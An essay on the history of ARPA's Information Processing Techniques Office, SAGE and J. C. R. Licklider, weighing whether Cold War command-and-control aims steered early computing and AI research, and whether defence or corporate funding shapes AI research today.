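# Command and control at ARPA's computing office in the 1960s, and whether defence funding steers AI research the same way today

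## How a Pentagon command-and-control project became the main funder of computing research

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was a small office in the US Department of Defense that paid for computer research from 1962 to 1986. It was part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was renamed DARPA in 1972. The office's contractors, many of them in universities, worked on computer graphics, artificial intelligence and the network that grew into the internet. Norberg (1997), a historian of computing who co-wrote a book on the office's history, writes in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* that AI research "virtually owes its progress to IPTO support and leadership".

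Officially, all this work was meant to improve military command and control. Historians disagree about whether that purpose determined which research was funded or just gave researchers a respectable reason to ask for money to build what they already wanted to build. The question still matters because defence and intelligence agencies continue to fund AI research, though companies now pay for most AI development.

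### Command and control, and SAGE

Command and control is the process of gathering information, making decisions and giving orders to direct military forces. For example, a radar operator reports an aircraft, an officer decides whether it is hostile, and another officer sends up a fighter. In the early 1960s this chain ran up to the President. *The Air Force and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (Sturm, 1966), an official history, describes a continuing effort to give the nation's leaders facilities for assessing and responding to crises.

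The first large computer system for this kind of work was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the US Air Force built to track and intercept Soviet bombers. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, George Valley, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lobbied the Air Force for better air defence. Telephones, teletypes and hand plotting were too slow and imprecise for the job. Valley saw that Whirlwind, a computer already under construction at MIT, might do it. Whirlwind had begun in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator, but its designer, Jay Forrester, had since turned it into a general-purpose machine that could respond to events as they happened.

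By then the Navy's research office was tired of paying for Whirlwind and planned to cut its funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000. The Air Force stepped in with money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing, the Navy office spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

The finished network had 23 direction centres. Each held two production versions of Whirlwind, one running and the other on standby as a backup. The machines took in data from more than a hundred sources, mostly radars, and displayed it on screens where operators tracked and identified aircraft. SAGE was "semi-automatic" because operators helped the computer with its procedures and commanders made the decisions. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last in 1963, at a total cost of between $8 billion and $12 billion.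 By then missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, and SAGE was out of date. Its longer-lasting by-products included magnetic-core memory, which was the standard form of computer memory until the early 1970s, and thousands of people who knew how to program.

### A spare computer and an underused contractor

Many of those programmers worked for the System Development Corporation (SDC) of Santa Monica, California. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force, had taken on much of SAGE's software in 1955. Within a year its SAGE division was larger than the rest of RAND, which spun it off as SDC, a non-profit company. SDC treated itself as a kind of university for programmers and did little to stop them leaving. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 had gone to other businesses.

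By about 1960 the Air Force's programmes needed less of SDC's work. The Air Force had also decided it could do without the AN/FSQ-32 (Q-32), a large computer it had acquired as a back-up for SAGE. One ARPA staff member of the period remembered the machine as an embarrassing "white elephant". Both problems reached the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Pentagon official who supervised ARPA.

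The Eisenhower administration founded ARPA in 1958, in the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and at first it was in effect the Pentagon's space agency. It soon lost that role to the new civilian agency NASA and to the armed services. ARPA had no laboratories and worked entirely through contracts, so it could take on odd jobs quickly. In 1960 and 1961 its supervisors gave it several, including toxicology and weather control. In June 1961 they added Command and Control Research, with $5.8 million to start. The money paid for shipping the Q-32 computer to Santa Monica, getting it running there, and having the System Development Corporation (SDC) use it. SDC was to write war-game scenarios backed by military, political and economic data, build a "command systems laboratory", and study methods of processing information.

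*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) instead traces the programme to pressure from President Kennedy, who called in 1961 for command systems that were "more flexible, more selective, more deliberate, better protected". The two accounts are compatible, since Kennedy's call could give the programme its purpose while the idle machine and contractor prompted the assignment. The evidence that they prompted it is mostly what ARPA staff remembered more than a decade later, because few documents on the assignment survive. But their memories fit the first year's spending well, when the entire programme consisted of one computer and one company.

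Most of ARPA's other miscellaneous projects from those years dwindled. The command-and-control project started with enough money that a new manager could change its direction without asking for more. The Pentagon's research director wanted the project, and then largely left it alone. The armed services were protective of their own fields, but they had little established interest in research on computers for command.

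### Licklider and his successors

The new manager was J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist who had studied hearing and speech and advised MIT on air defence. He had then run research groups at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that was moving into computers. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, hired him in October 1962 to run command and control and a small programme in behavioural science. Missile defence took up most of Ruina's time, and Licklider was largely free to do as he liked.

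He was convinced that better command required interactive computing, in which a person works with a running computer instead of handing in a job and waiting for the output. He had SDC convert the Q-32 to time-sharing, switching one computer among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone, and the system was running by June 1963. He also used meetings at SDC to find out who was doing the best work elsewhere, then sent the money there. SDC's share fell from about $6 million to roughly a third of that by the time he left in 1964. The whole programme grew from $9 million in fiscal 1963 to about $14 million two years later, and the National Research Council notes that its budget was far larger than those of other agencies such as the Navy's research office.

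By early 1964 ARPA had split off behavioural science and renamed the rest of the office the Information Processing Techniques Office to match its work. SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in a catalogue of archival records, therefore dates the office from 1964, while most histories count from Licklider's arrival.

Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland as his successor, a young computer graphics specialist whose work he had admired at MIT. Robert Taylor, who came from NASA, took over in 1966 and started the project to link the office's computers into a network. Lawrence Roberts, recruited from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build it, was director from 1969 to 1973. Licklider returned for 1974 and part of 1975. David Russell followed, then Robert Kahn, one of the network's designers, from 1979 to 1985, and finally Saul Amarel. In June 1986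 DARPA merged the office with another to form the Information Science and Technology Office. The agency later revived the old name, and its online timeline page, *Information Processing Techniques Office*, gives the office's lifespan as nearly 50 years.

### How the office gave out its money

The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university science, used peer review, in which other scientists judged each proposal. IPTO hardly used outside reviewers. Instead, a programme manager chose the research themes and contractors for a block of agency money. Taylor recalled that a manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA before work could begin. DARPA's anniversary history, *50 Years of Bridging the Gap*, still describes the programme manager as the person "who conceives and owns the program".

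The office had a tiny staff. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's AI effort in the 1980s, lists a director, a few programme managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries, with outside firms and other Pentagon offices handling the contract paperwork. Proposals that took months or years elsewhere could get an answer in weeks, sometimes days. The office had no duty to spread its funds around the country, and most of the money went to a few places, above all MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. It preferred large teams to individuals because it believed individuals could find support anywhere. Several of its contracts ran for years, long enough for a graduate student to finish a doctorate.

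ARPA supervised its researchers lightly. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research who worked at Carnegie Mellon, said of the agency's grants in the 1960s, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". His group told the agency its plans only in general terms. Newell was a grateful recipient looking back, though, and ARPA's managers remembered being ruthless about moving money away from projects that disappointed them. Both accounts could be true, since a manager can ask few questions during a contract and still decline to renew it.

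The arrangement had an obvious weakness, since managers came from the research groups they funded and usually went back to them. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague, Robert Fano, develop the proposal for Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing programme, and apparently reviewed it alone before sending it to Ruina for approval. A few years later Licklider was directing the project. Roland finds surprisingly little complaint about this, even from computer scientists outside the circle. He does point out a subtler problem, that an office will rarely hear other views of the field if it hires only people who share its own. The process was sometimes more formal, as when Roberts advertised for bids to build the network.

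These habits make it hard to measure the influence of the military purpose. A modern funder usually publishes a solicitation, a call for proposals that describes the research the funder wants, and one can compare the call with the proposals submitted. IPTO in the 1960s left much less evidence of that kind. If command and control shaped a project, it did so mostly through a programme manager's thinking or the case the manager made to the director of ARPA. Norberg's summary can support either side of the argument. He writes that the office picked its programmes to remove bottlenecks in command and control, and also that its staff had unusual freedom to promote research as they saw fit, within the agency's mission.

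### Basic and applied research

The Pentagon's budget added another constraint. It sorts research and development into numbered categories, and in the 1960s all of ARPA's money came from the first two, 6.1 and 6.2. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2018) gives the current definitions. Category 6.1, basic research, aims at understanding "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", though it must be in fields that bear on long-term national security. Category 6.2, applied research, seeks the means "to meet a recognized and specific need", short of developing an actual system. Higher numbers cover prototypes, weapons in development and upgrades to equipment already in service. In the 1960s, 6.2 was called "exploratory development", which sounds closer to hardware than "applied research",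 so the current wording is only a rough guide to what officials then had in mind.

A researcher with 6.1 money can defend a project by saying that nobody understands how machines might solve problems, but one with 6.2 money has to identify a military need that the answer would help to meet. IPTO drew on both categories and counted artificial intelligence among its interests in basic research. An official could therefore change what a project's leaders had to promise by moving it from one category to the other, even if the people and the computer stayed the same.

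### Four ways a sponsor's purpose can act

"Sponsor framing" is the effect of a funder's stated purpose on which research people propose, choose, expand, measure or drop. It can act in four ways, and Whirlwind and the Q-32 show why it helps to distinguish them.

A sponsor's purpose can affect the choice of topic. SDC wrote war-game scenarios in 1961 and 1962 because its sponsor had asked for work on command, and a software company probably would not otherwise have put together that mixture of military and economic data. But Forrester had settled on a fast general-purpose digital computer for Whirlwind by 1946, years before Valley came looking for one, so the idea did not come from air defence.

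A sponsor can also affect a project's scale, and perhaps its survival, even when the idea is entirely the researcher's own. Air defence mattered greatly to Whirlwind because the Air Force paid to finish the machine when the Navy was about to cut its funding sharply.

A funder's purpose can also determine what counts as success and how people test for it. A laboratory machine can break down for an afternoon without much harm, but a machine that watches for bombers cannot, so every SAGE centre had a second computer. In research, a funder may similarly require a particular test, a target score or a demonstration on a fixed date. IPTO imposed few such requirements on Newell in the 1960s.

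The last effect is on how work is described. The National Research Council observes that Project MAC was presented to the military as a command-and-control programme, although Licklider's aims were much broader. Taken alone, this looks like the weakest kind of framing, a new label on work that would have gone ahead anyway. But the label can constrain the work later, if a new official takes the old justification literally and asks for the military results it promised.

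Funding can affect the topics researchers choose, the scale of their work, the tests they are required to run, and the way they describe what they do. Each effect needs different evidence. For topics, historians can look at what researchers were proposing before the money arrived. For scale, they can compare budgets with what other funders were offering. They can find required tests in contracts and in the way people report results. To detect a change of wording, they have to compare what the same person told Congress or a general with what they told colleagues. A historian who finds that Licklider wanted interactive computing before he joined ARPA has learned a good deal about the effect on topics but very little about the effect on scale.

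## The case that command and control steered the research

The strongest argument that military aims steered the research comes from the historian Paul Edwards's book *The Closed World* (1996). In the opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, he argues that Cold War strategy affected computers "even at the level of design" and influenced how psychologists and AI researchers understood the mind, though he does not claim that generals wrote research plans.

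### From foreign policy to computers

Edwards starts with the Truman Doctrine. In a 1947 speech asking Congress for military aid to Greece and Turkey, President Truman implied that the United States would support anticommunist forces anywhere. Four years later General Douglas MacArthur told senators that the country could and should "defend every place". Truman disowned him, but in Edwards's view MacArthur had only followed the policy to its logical conclusion. A government with commitments on every continent has to know what is happening everywhere, and one that fears a nuclear attack has to react very fast. Commanders therefore wanted automatic surveillance and centralised decisions, and computers made both look possible.

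Edwards calls this outlook, together with the machines and routines that supported it, "closed-world discourse". The closed world is the globe imagined as a single system that people at the centre can watch and manage. His most vivid example is Operation Igloo White, which the Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year. The Air Force scattered thousands of sensors, some disguised as twigs or animal droppings, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route through Laos. Computers in Thailand turned the signals into moving marks on a map and calculated where a truck was heading, and operators radioed the position to jets. The process normally took five minutes or less. The guerrillas learned to set off the sensors with taped engine noise and bags of urine. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, but in 1971 a Senate subcommittee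 pointed out that the previous year's claims exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam.

The funding is the easiest part of the argument to document. Edwards's second chapter gives the figures, and The Cache Flush's 2023 podcast episode *The Closed World* repeats many of them. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that in 1950 the federal government, mainly its military agencies, spent $15 million to $20 million on computer development, while industry spent less than $5 million. IBM paid for its first production computer itself, but only after 18 Defense Department customers had signed letters of intent. For more than two decades AI received as much as 80 per cent of its yearly funding from ARPA. Flamm writes in his chapter *Military Roots* that it was "no accident" that the armed services largely financed the computer's postwar development.

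Edwards rejects the explanation that the armed forces simply had a lot of calculating to do, because it reads the outcome back into the origins. He quotes General William Westmoreland, who looked forward after Vietnam to an army built around an automated control system, and sees in this "technological utopia, not practical necessity". Igloo White supports his argument, since officials went on counting it a success despite the evidence from the ground. If Edwards is right, an unrealistic military purpose can direct money for years.

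### What strategy is supposed to have done to the machines

In *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, the historian Rosenzweig (1998) reports Edwards's boldest claim about design, that digital computers won out over analogue ones because they suited centralised command, not because they were inherently better. An analogue computer represents one quantity, such as an aircraft's speed, by another, such as a voltage. A digital computer works with discrete symbols, so it can do a new task when given a new program. SAGE gives the claim some support, because its computers had to exchange radar reports over telephone lines, which is much easier with digits than with voltages.

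Edwards also uses Licklider as evidence. He traces Licklider's interest in interactive computing, which other historians treat as an intellectual matter, to the Second World War, when Licklider worked in a Harvard laboratory on reducing noise in battlefield communications. In his best-known paper, from 1960, Licklider objected to the delays of non-interactive computing and asked readers to imagine directing a battle on such a schedule. In 1978 he wrote that interactive computing and networking both "had their origins in the SAGE system". This is good evidence that he took the military problem seriously. In the same period, though, he complained that the Pentagon's worldwide command system still used an operating system designed for non-interactive computing. More than a decade after IPTO began paying for interactive computing, the commanders it was meant to serve still did not have it in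 their main system.

### A theory of mind that suited the machines

A bomber or radar station depends on people as well as machinery, and people are slow and make mistakes. To predict how the whole system will perform, an engineer needs to describe the operator in terms that also fit the equipment. Edwards says that this called for a theory of human psychology "commensurable with the theory of machines". Wartime researchers accordingly treated a gunner or radio operator as a channel that takes in signals, processes them at a limited speed and sends out responses. Edwards argues that cognitive psychology and AI inherited this picture from the people and projects that the war and the Cold War had brought together.

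Allen Newell's career fits the account well. Before he became a leading recipient of ARPA money, he worked at RAND in the early 1950s on a simulated air-defence centre, where psychologists watched crews handle imaginary raids. There he met Herbert Simon, with whom he later wrote some of the first AI programs. Both came to think of people and computers as processors of symbols.

The theory that a mind is an information processor also had an origin outside the military, which Edwards himself describes. In a 1937 paper on the foundations of mathematics, the British mathematician Alan Turing compared the successive states of a calculating machine to the states of mind of a person doing sums by hand. He had no military sponsor at the time. Defence money therefore did not create the theory, but it remains plausible that defence projects gave it laboratories and a practical use, so that it grew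 faster than its rivals.

### Who pushed whom

Edwards rejects stories in which a dominant group simply chooses the technology it wants. He argues in the second chapter that military support was "rarely benign or disinterested", but also that civilians pushed for the use of computers on military problems more often than military planners did. In a statement for the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*, he says of SAGE that "the initiative lay with scientists and engineers", who gave the armed forces a language of automated command as well as the machines. George Valley's lobbying of the Air Force is a clear example.

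This makes the thesis stronger in one respect, because Edwards does not need to show that generals gave orders. Scientists could sincerely follow their own ideas while the Cold War determined which ideas seemed urgent and which were funded. But it also makes the thesis harder to refute. If military initiative counts as steering, and civilian initiative counts as evidence that civilians had absorbed military aims, very little could count against it. Historians who think the funder and the researchers each enlisted the other in their own plans start from much the same facts.

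Rosenzweig's main complaint is that Edwards "never makes clear precisely how computing would look different today" without defence money. He asks whether we would have analogue computers on our desks, or none at all. He also thinks Edwards pays too little attention to the antiwar movement and the counterculture. The ARPANET, the computer network that IPTO built from 1969, is a difficult case for a theory of central control. Some defence officials distrusted it at first because subordinates could send messages without their commanders' approval. By 1973 three-quarters of its traffic was e-mail, which had begun with an engineer working on his own. If the technical design had favoured central command, users should have found it harder to use the network for other purposes.

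Vahrenkamp (2018) disputes the claim about digital computers, arguing that mathematicians drove the development of the high-speed digital computer for academic purposes, while Cold War weapons research mainly used analogue machines. This counts against the view that digital computers were developed simply because the armed forces needed them. It counts less against Edwards, who himself says that civilians usually took the lead. But by Edwards's own account, the digital idea also came before the military money. Several American inventors and Konrad Zuse in Germany independently began building automatic digital calculators in the late 1930s, and Zuse had a working programmable one by 1941. Their work attracted little notice until the war created a demand for it, and military money then greatly expanded work on digital machines.

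### The same dispute in physics

Historians of physics had already been arguing about whether military funding steers research. Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, examined the field that produced the laser and the atomic clock, starting from the military's near-monopoly on funding. Citing Forman, Kaiser (2020) reports in *Cold War Classroom*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, that the military supplied 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Forman argued that this patronage redirected physics towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. He thought physicists overlooked the change because they still felt free to choose their own problems.

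In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), the historian Daniel Kevles replied that the charge that military funding distorted physics assumes a physics free of any patron's interests. He argued that no such physics has ever existed, since physicists have always depended on patrons such as universities, foundations or industrial firms. He also stressed how much the military money bought. High-energy particle physics flourished alongside microelectronics, and the field became more diverse.

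Kevles is right that physics had no natural course from which anyone could measure a departure. But Forman's historical claim does not depend on one. Physics under the Pentagon may have differed from physics under, say, a large civilian science agency, and one can ask how without calling either version pure. One might still regret the difference on political grounds, but Forman can no longer suggest that something had gone wrong with physics itself.

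Bromberg's article *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) tests the claim on individuals, using the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that Forman's side relies on. She found that the people who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. This is strong evidence that military work did not crowd out individual physicists' fundamental work. It is weaker evidence about the discipline as a whole, because the jobs on offer and the skills students learn can shift its balance even if every senior physicist stays interested in fundamental questions.

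### What a sponsor leaves unknown

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, shifted attention from the research that sponsors fund to the research they neglect. Her book *Science on a Mission* (2021) is about American oceanography, whose main funder during the Cold War was the Navy. The Navy wanted to find Soviet submarines and hide its own. Sound travels much further under water than light or radio, so the Navy funded research on how the ocean's temperature and depth bend sound. Oceanographers learned a great deal about how sound travels through the ocean and much less about the ocean as a habitat.

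Secrecy made the gaps worse. The Navy classified detailed measurements of sea-floor depth, so many geologists could not use them in the debate over whether continents move. The neglect of biology became obvious in the 1990s, when oceanographers proposed to track global warming by sending low-frequency sound across the Pacific. Biologists and campaigners asked what the noise would do to whales, but little research had been done on the question.

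It is hard to show that a sponsor caused a gap of this kind. Researchers do not leave records of projects they never thought of, and marine biologists might have been short of money under any patron. Sponsors can also fill a gap by accident. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, the small submarine from which scientists in 1977 explored hot springs on the Pacific floor and found them crowded with unknown animals. Oreskes's case is most convincing where the Navy withheld data, such as the depth measurements, because one can identify the data and the people who were refused them.

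### From "funded by" to "shaped by"

Edwards, Forman and Oreskes all begin with a sponsor's large share of the money, but a large share alone is weak evidence of steering. An agency that pays for 80 of every 100 projects in a field, but funds topics in the same proportions as researchers propose them, makes the field bigger without changing its mix of topics. An agency that pays for only five projects can change the field a great deal if one of them produces a tool that everybody else adopts. ARPA's 80 per cent share of AI funding is strong evidence that AI would have been much smaller without ARPA, but it doesn't show whether the research itself would have been different.

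A sponsor can also steer a field without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose half the people in a young field want to build programs that reason with symbols, half want to build machines that learn from examples, and a sponsor supports mostly the first group. Within ten years that group has trained most of the students and holds most of the professorships, though each member can truthfully say that nobody told them what to study. So the freedom that Newell remembered cannot settle the question. He is a good witness to how ARPA treated the people it chose, but he could not say what had happened to those it passed over.

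Better evidence would come from comparing researchers who had similar interests but different patrons, or countries whose armed forces wanted different things. Another useful comparison is between the proposals a sponsor accepted and the ones it turned down, which is easier to make for the present-day Pentagon than for IPTO. Cases where a sponsor changed its stated purpose but kept the funding in place would also help. If the research changed too, the purpose had some influence on it.

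The histories themselves provide a small example of how funding can shape research. Rosenzweig points out that the Defense Department paid for the main history of IPTO, by Norberg and Judy O'Neill, and that the idea for it came from the office's last director. He thinks this partly explains why the book concentrates on the office and celebrates its managers. Edwards gave a far darker account of much the same period. But he also differs from Norberg and O'Neill in training and theory, and they might well have admired IPTO without the department's funding.

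### The argument applied to AI now

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, applied the Cold War comparison to present-day AI in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argued that technology companies, now the dominant patrons, have an influence over research like the one the military had in the Cold War. Modern AI depends on large amounts of data and computing power, which a handful of firms control, so academics who want to work at the forefront need the firms' money, machines or permission. Whittaker also warned that plans for a national computing resource for academics, which supporters justified partly by competition with China, could deepen this dependence by renting the machines from the same companies.

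The comparison is strongest on access. A company that can withdraw the computers, or refuse to let outsiders study its models, resembles the Navy with its depth measurements. The comparison is weaker as evidence about research topics, because it assumes that the military redirected Cold War science, which Kevles and Bromberg dispute. Whittaker's essay also argues from history rather than measurement. One could test its argument by comparing what academics study with and without company support, allowing for companies' preference for people who already share their interests.

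Edwards returned to his thesis in May 2026, in a talk at Politecnico di Torino (2026). He is more cautious in the abstract than in the book, asking "whether and how" the argument applies to military AI in this century. The strategic pressure he names is that faster, stealthier weapons leave commanders less and less time to decide, much as the bomber and the missile did in the 1950s. The difference he notes is that private companies now market AI tools to the American and other NATO forces.

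Civilian salesmanship fits the old thesis, in which scientists did most of the pushing. But Valley needed Air Force money to finish Whirlwind, whereas a company that sells the Pentagon a model already built for other customers didn't need military money to build it. To show that strategy is again shaping AI "at the level of design", Edwards would need cases in which companies trained or tested their general models differently because a military buyer wanted it.

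## The case that researchers set the agenda and command and control justified it

Licklider wanted interactive computing before he worked for the Pentagon, and told the Pentagon so. His account of his two years at ARPA supports a simpler explanation than Edwards's. A small group of researchers already knew what they wanted to build, one of them gained control of a budget, and he could justify spending it on their work by citing command and control.

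### An argument the Pentagon could accept

In 1962 Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, wanted somebody to manage the SDC contract and build a larger programme around it. Licklider went to see him with Fred Frick, whom he knew from Harvard's psychology department. Neither wanted to leave his job, but Eugene Fubini, a senior research official at the Pentagon, persuaded them that one of them should. Licklider (1988) recalled in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* that they tossed a coin to decide which.

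Licklider argued to Ruina and Fubini that commanders needed to work directly with a running computer, because they had to decide quickly while the situation was changing. Most computers of the time worked by batch processing, which kept users waiting for their output. Nobody could direct a battle, he said, if he had to "write the program in the middle of the battle". He told them that hardly any interactive computing existed, but that people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were eager to create it, so the Defense Department could get what it needed by paying them.

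The historian Russell (2001) opens *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* with Licklider's summary of his argument, that "command and control essentially depends on interactive computing". According to Licklider, Fubini and Ruina both agreed completely.

If commanders need interactive computing, money spent on it should eventually help them, even if the research isn't about command. The same computers will also help librarians and chemists, so Licklider could support people who had no interest in command. When he negotiated with MIT over Project MAC, he insisted on time-sharing and artificial intelligence, and he said he would have been very unhappy without a project that modelled protein molecules.

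The Air Force already had a kind of interactive computing in SAGE, but this supports the argument less than it seems to. The Air Force still lacked a machine that an officer could use on an unforeseen problem, and Licklider had explained why that mattered two years before ARPA hired him.

### "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers like that of two unlike organisms that live in close dependence, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

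In 1957 he had kept a record of his own working hours to try to measure how much of the work was routine. About 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the data to a common form, and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

Licklider wanted the partnership to help people work out what their problem was, since existing computers could only solve problems already stated exactly. He also wanted computers to keep up with events. He illustrated the delay with a commander directing a battle, who formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to prepare the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating. Licklider wanted decisions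 made "without inflexible dependence on predetermined programs", and he classed "semi-automatic" systems as failed attempts at full automation.

Much of "Man-Computer Symbiosis" has nothing to do with war. Licklider's time record describes a scientist's day, and the "thinking center" he imagined for the 1970s resembled a library. But he also thought a military commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision, whereas a company president would want such a computer only as a hobby, because business moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. He was therefore already citing a military need in 1960, and did not invent it to please Ruina. He did have a military sponsor by then, however, as Kita notes that he later named the Air Force's research command as the main source of money for the paper.

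The paper also includes a forecast that affected what Licklider could honestly promise later. An Air Force study group had estimated that AI programs working alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, but he expected a long period before then in which people and computers would achieve the most by working together. He joked that it might last 10 years or 500.

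### A careful promise about AI

In November 1962, about a month after taking office, Licklider attended a conference on military information systems. The resulting book, published in 1964, included his "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control". Given the title and the audience, one might have expected him to promise a great deal.

In passages Kita quotes, Licklider wrote that AI research would "come to grips with" some basic problems of command. He said it "may have practical bearing" on command, because AI researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic". Kita concludes that Licklider carefully avoided promising an early application to automated command systems. The National Research Council gives a stronger summary of the same paper, reporting that he called AI central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command systems.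 The quoted wording fits the cautious reading better, and promising quick results would have contradicted the forecast Licklider had published in 1960.

The phrase "happen to be relevant" shows that researchers had chosen their problems for their own reasons, and an official was now pointing out that the military had a use for the answers. Licklider published this at the time, in a book about military systems.

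He also argued in the paper that time-sharing saved money, because a complex system needs a great deal of programming and sharing one large, fast computer makes each programmer's work cheaper. Kita finds this inadequate as a military argument. Licklider himself had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical systems such as SAGE, and early time-sharing could not drive the graphic displays that commanders needed. Universities that could not buy a computer for every researcher had more to gain from sharing than an air-defence centre did. In *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), which James Pelkey recorded in 1988, Licklider said that everything was so expensive that "it had to be timeshared". Expense is a better reason for a research office to share computers than for claiming that command depended on sharing them.

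### "In whatever fashion we thought best"

Licklider did not remember anyone telling him to run command and control. Officials in the Defense Secretary's office assumed that was his job, but he got them to say "interactive computing" instead whenever he could. "I did not feel much pressure to make a military case for anything," he told historians.

Licklider even avoided a Pentagon official's direct request for the thing he was advocating. The official had 24 databases and wanted to consult all of them from a terminal in his office. Licklider found that most of them used batch processing and that converting the records would cost millions of dollars. He stayed out of it because he thought the research would give the official what he wanted in about ten years.

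Others remembered the same freedom. Allan Blue, an administrator at IPTO from 1965 to 1977, said that before 1970 the office funded good people, with "no concern with relevance". Allen Newell wrote in 1984, in his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of Reports on Artificial Intelligence*, that the agency's money built up the field "in whatever fashion we thought best". The National Research Council, which quotes him, adds that the office's AI categories were very broad, from problem solving to pattern recognition. So for ten years or more, Newell, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who led the main AI groups, could regard their work as largely free of immediate applications.

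They had also chosen their topics before ARPA funded them. In 1955 McCarthy and Minsky, with colleagues from Bell Laboratories and IBM, proposed a summer study of machine intelligence, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500 for it. By 1956 Newell and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems in logic, though the Air Force paid for almost all of that work through RAND. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky set up an AI project at MIT with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. A few years later AI received about a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million annual budget. IPTO greatly expanded work on questions that these researchers were already asking.

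Licklider's career lets us compare one researcher's choices under several sponsors, which Edwards's argument does not do. Before ARPA, with money from the Council on Library Resources, he worked on an interactive system for studying technical documents. After ARPA he went to IBM, where he saw his main task as moving the company into interactive computing. He kept the same aim under each sponsor, although he had developed some of his ideas in earlier papers for the Air Force. He found IBM much harder to influence than the universities.

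### How this view reads defence money now

If Licklider's experience is typical, AI researchers can accept defence money and keep their own research questions. Someone who wants to know why image-recognition programs fail on unfamiliar pictures can propose the experiments they already had in mind to an agency worried about mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. On this view, a new sponsor changes how a proposal justifies the experiments much more than it changes the experiments themselves.

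Licklider also saw the limits of this argument. He said that soldiers, businessmen and scientists all need the same system at the level of a block diagram, an engineer's drawing of a system as a few labelled boxes. Their needs differ in the details, however. A scientist studying speech wants a computer to follow continuous talk, whereas an intelligence officer may only want it to pick out a few critical words. Academics who simulate a Morse code operator want to advance the theory of AI, while the armed forces want a simulator that works. Licklider thought a single project could still satisfy both if it was designed to.

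How far researchers can use defence money to pursue their own agenda depends on how much detail the funder specifies. Almost anyone who studies reliability can apply if an agency asks for "reliable AI", but they have much less room if it names the task, the data and the required score. It also depends on who matches the research to the military need. Licklider did this from inside the Pentagon for people he already admired, while a professor who applies from outside needs a programme manager willing to do the same.

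### Grateful witnesses

Nearly all this testimony comes from people who benefited from the arrangement. *Computing's Johnny Appleseed*, a profile of Licklider, lists Newell, Simon and their colleague Alan Perlis among the people he funded to create a "center of excellence" at Carnegie. Newell, Blue and Licklider gave their accounts in the 1980s, when the work had clearly succeeded. The testimony includes no one Licklider turned down and few of those who had to change their plans.

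Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed an interactive workstation with its own local computer. Licklider asked him to connect a display to SDC's shared machine in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive. Licklider admitted that SDC's staff also disliked being told what to do and had every right to their own vision. The claim that researchers set the agenda is therefore too generous, because Licklider, one researcher with a budget, set much of it and sometimes overruled the others.

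A memo from the time provides a partial check on the memories. In April 1963 Licklider sent the people he funded a *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network*. He began by apologising for postponing their meeting. His office, which he still called ARPA Command & Control Research, had an urgent new task from above. In a later passage, which Russell quotes, he told them that "the military greatly needs solutions" to many of the problems they would meet in using the new computers. He hoped they would cooperate for their own advantage and in doing so produce what the armed forces needed.

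He talked to researchers about military needs and to the Pentagon about interactive computing. If command and control had been only a cover story, one would expect the reverse, since he would have had little reason to repeat it to his fellow enthusiasts. What he told each group supports his later claim that "it wasn't just to fund our stuff".

### Norberg's objection

Norberg says the office picked its programmes to remove bottlenecks in command and control, and designed them around particular objectives rather than as general support for computing. If he is right, the military purpose was more than a justification. Evidence that researchers felt free does not refute this, because his claim is about how the office selected work.

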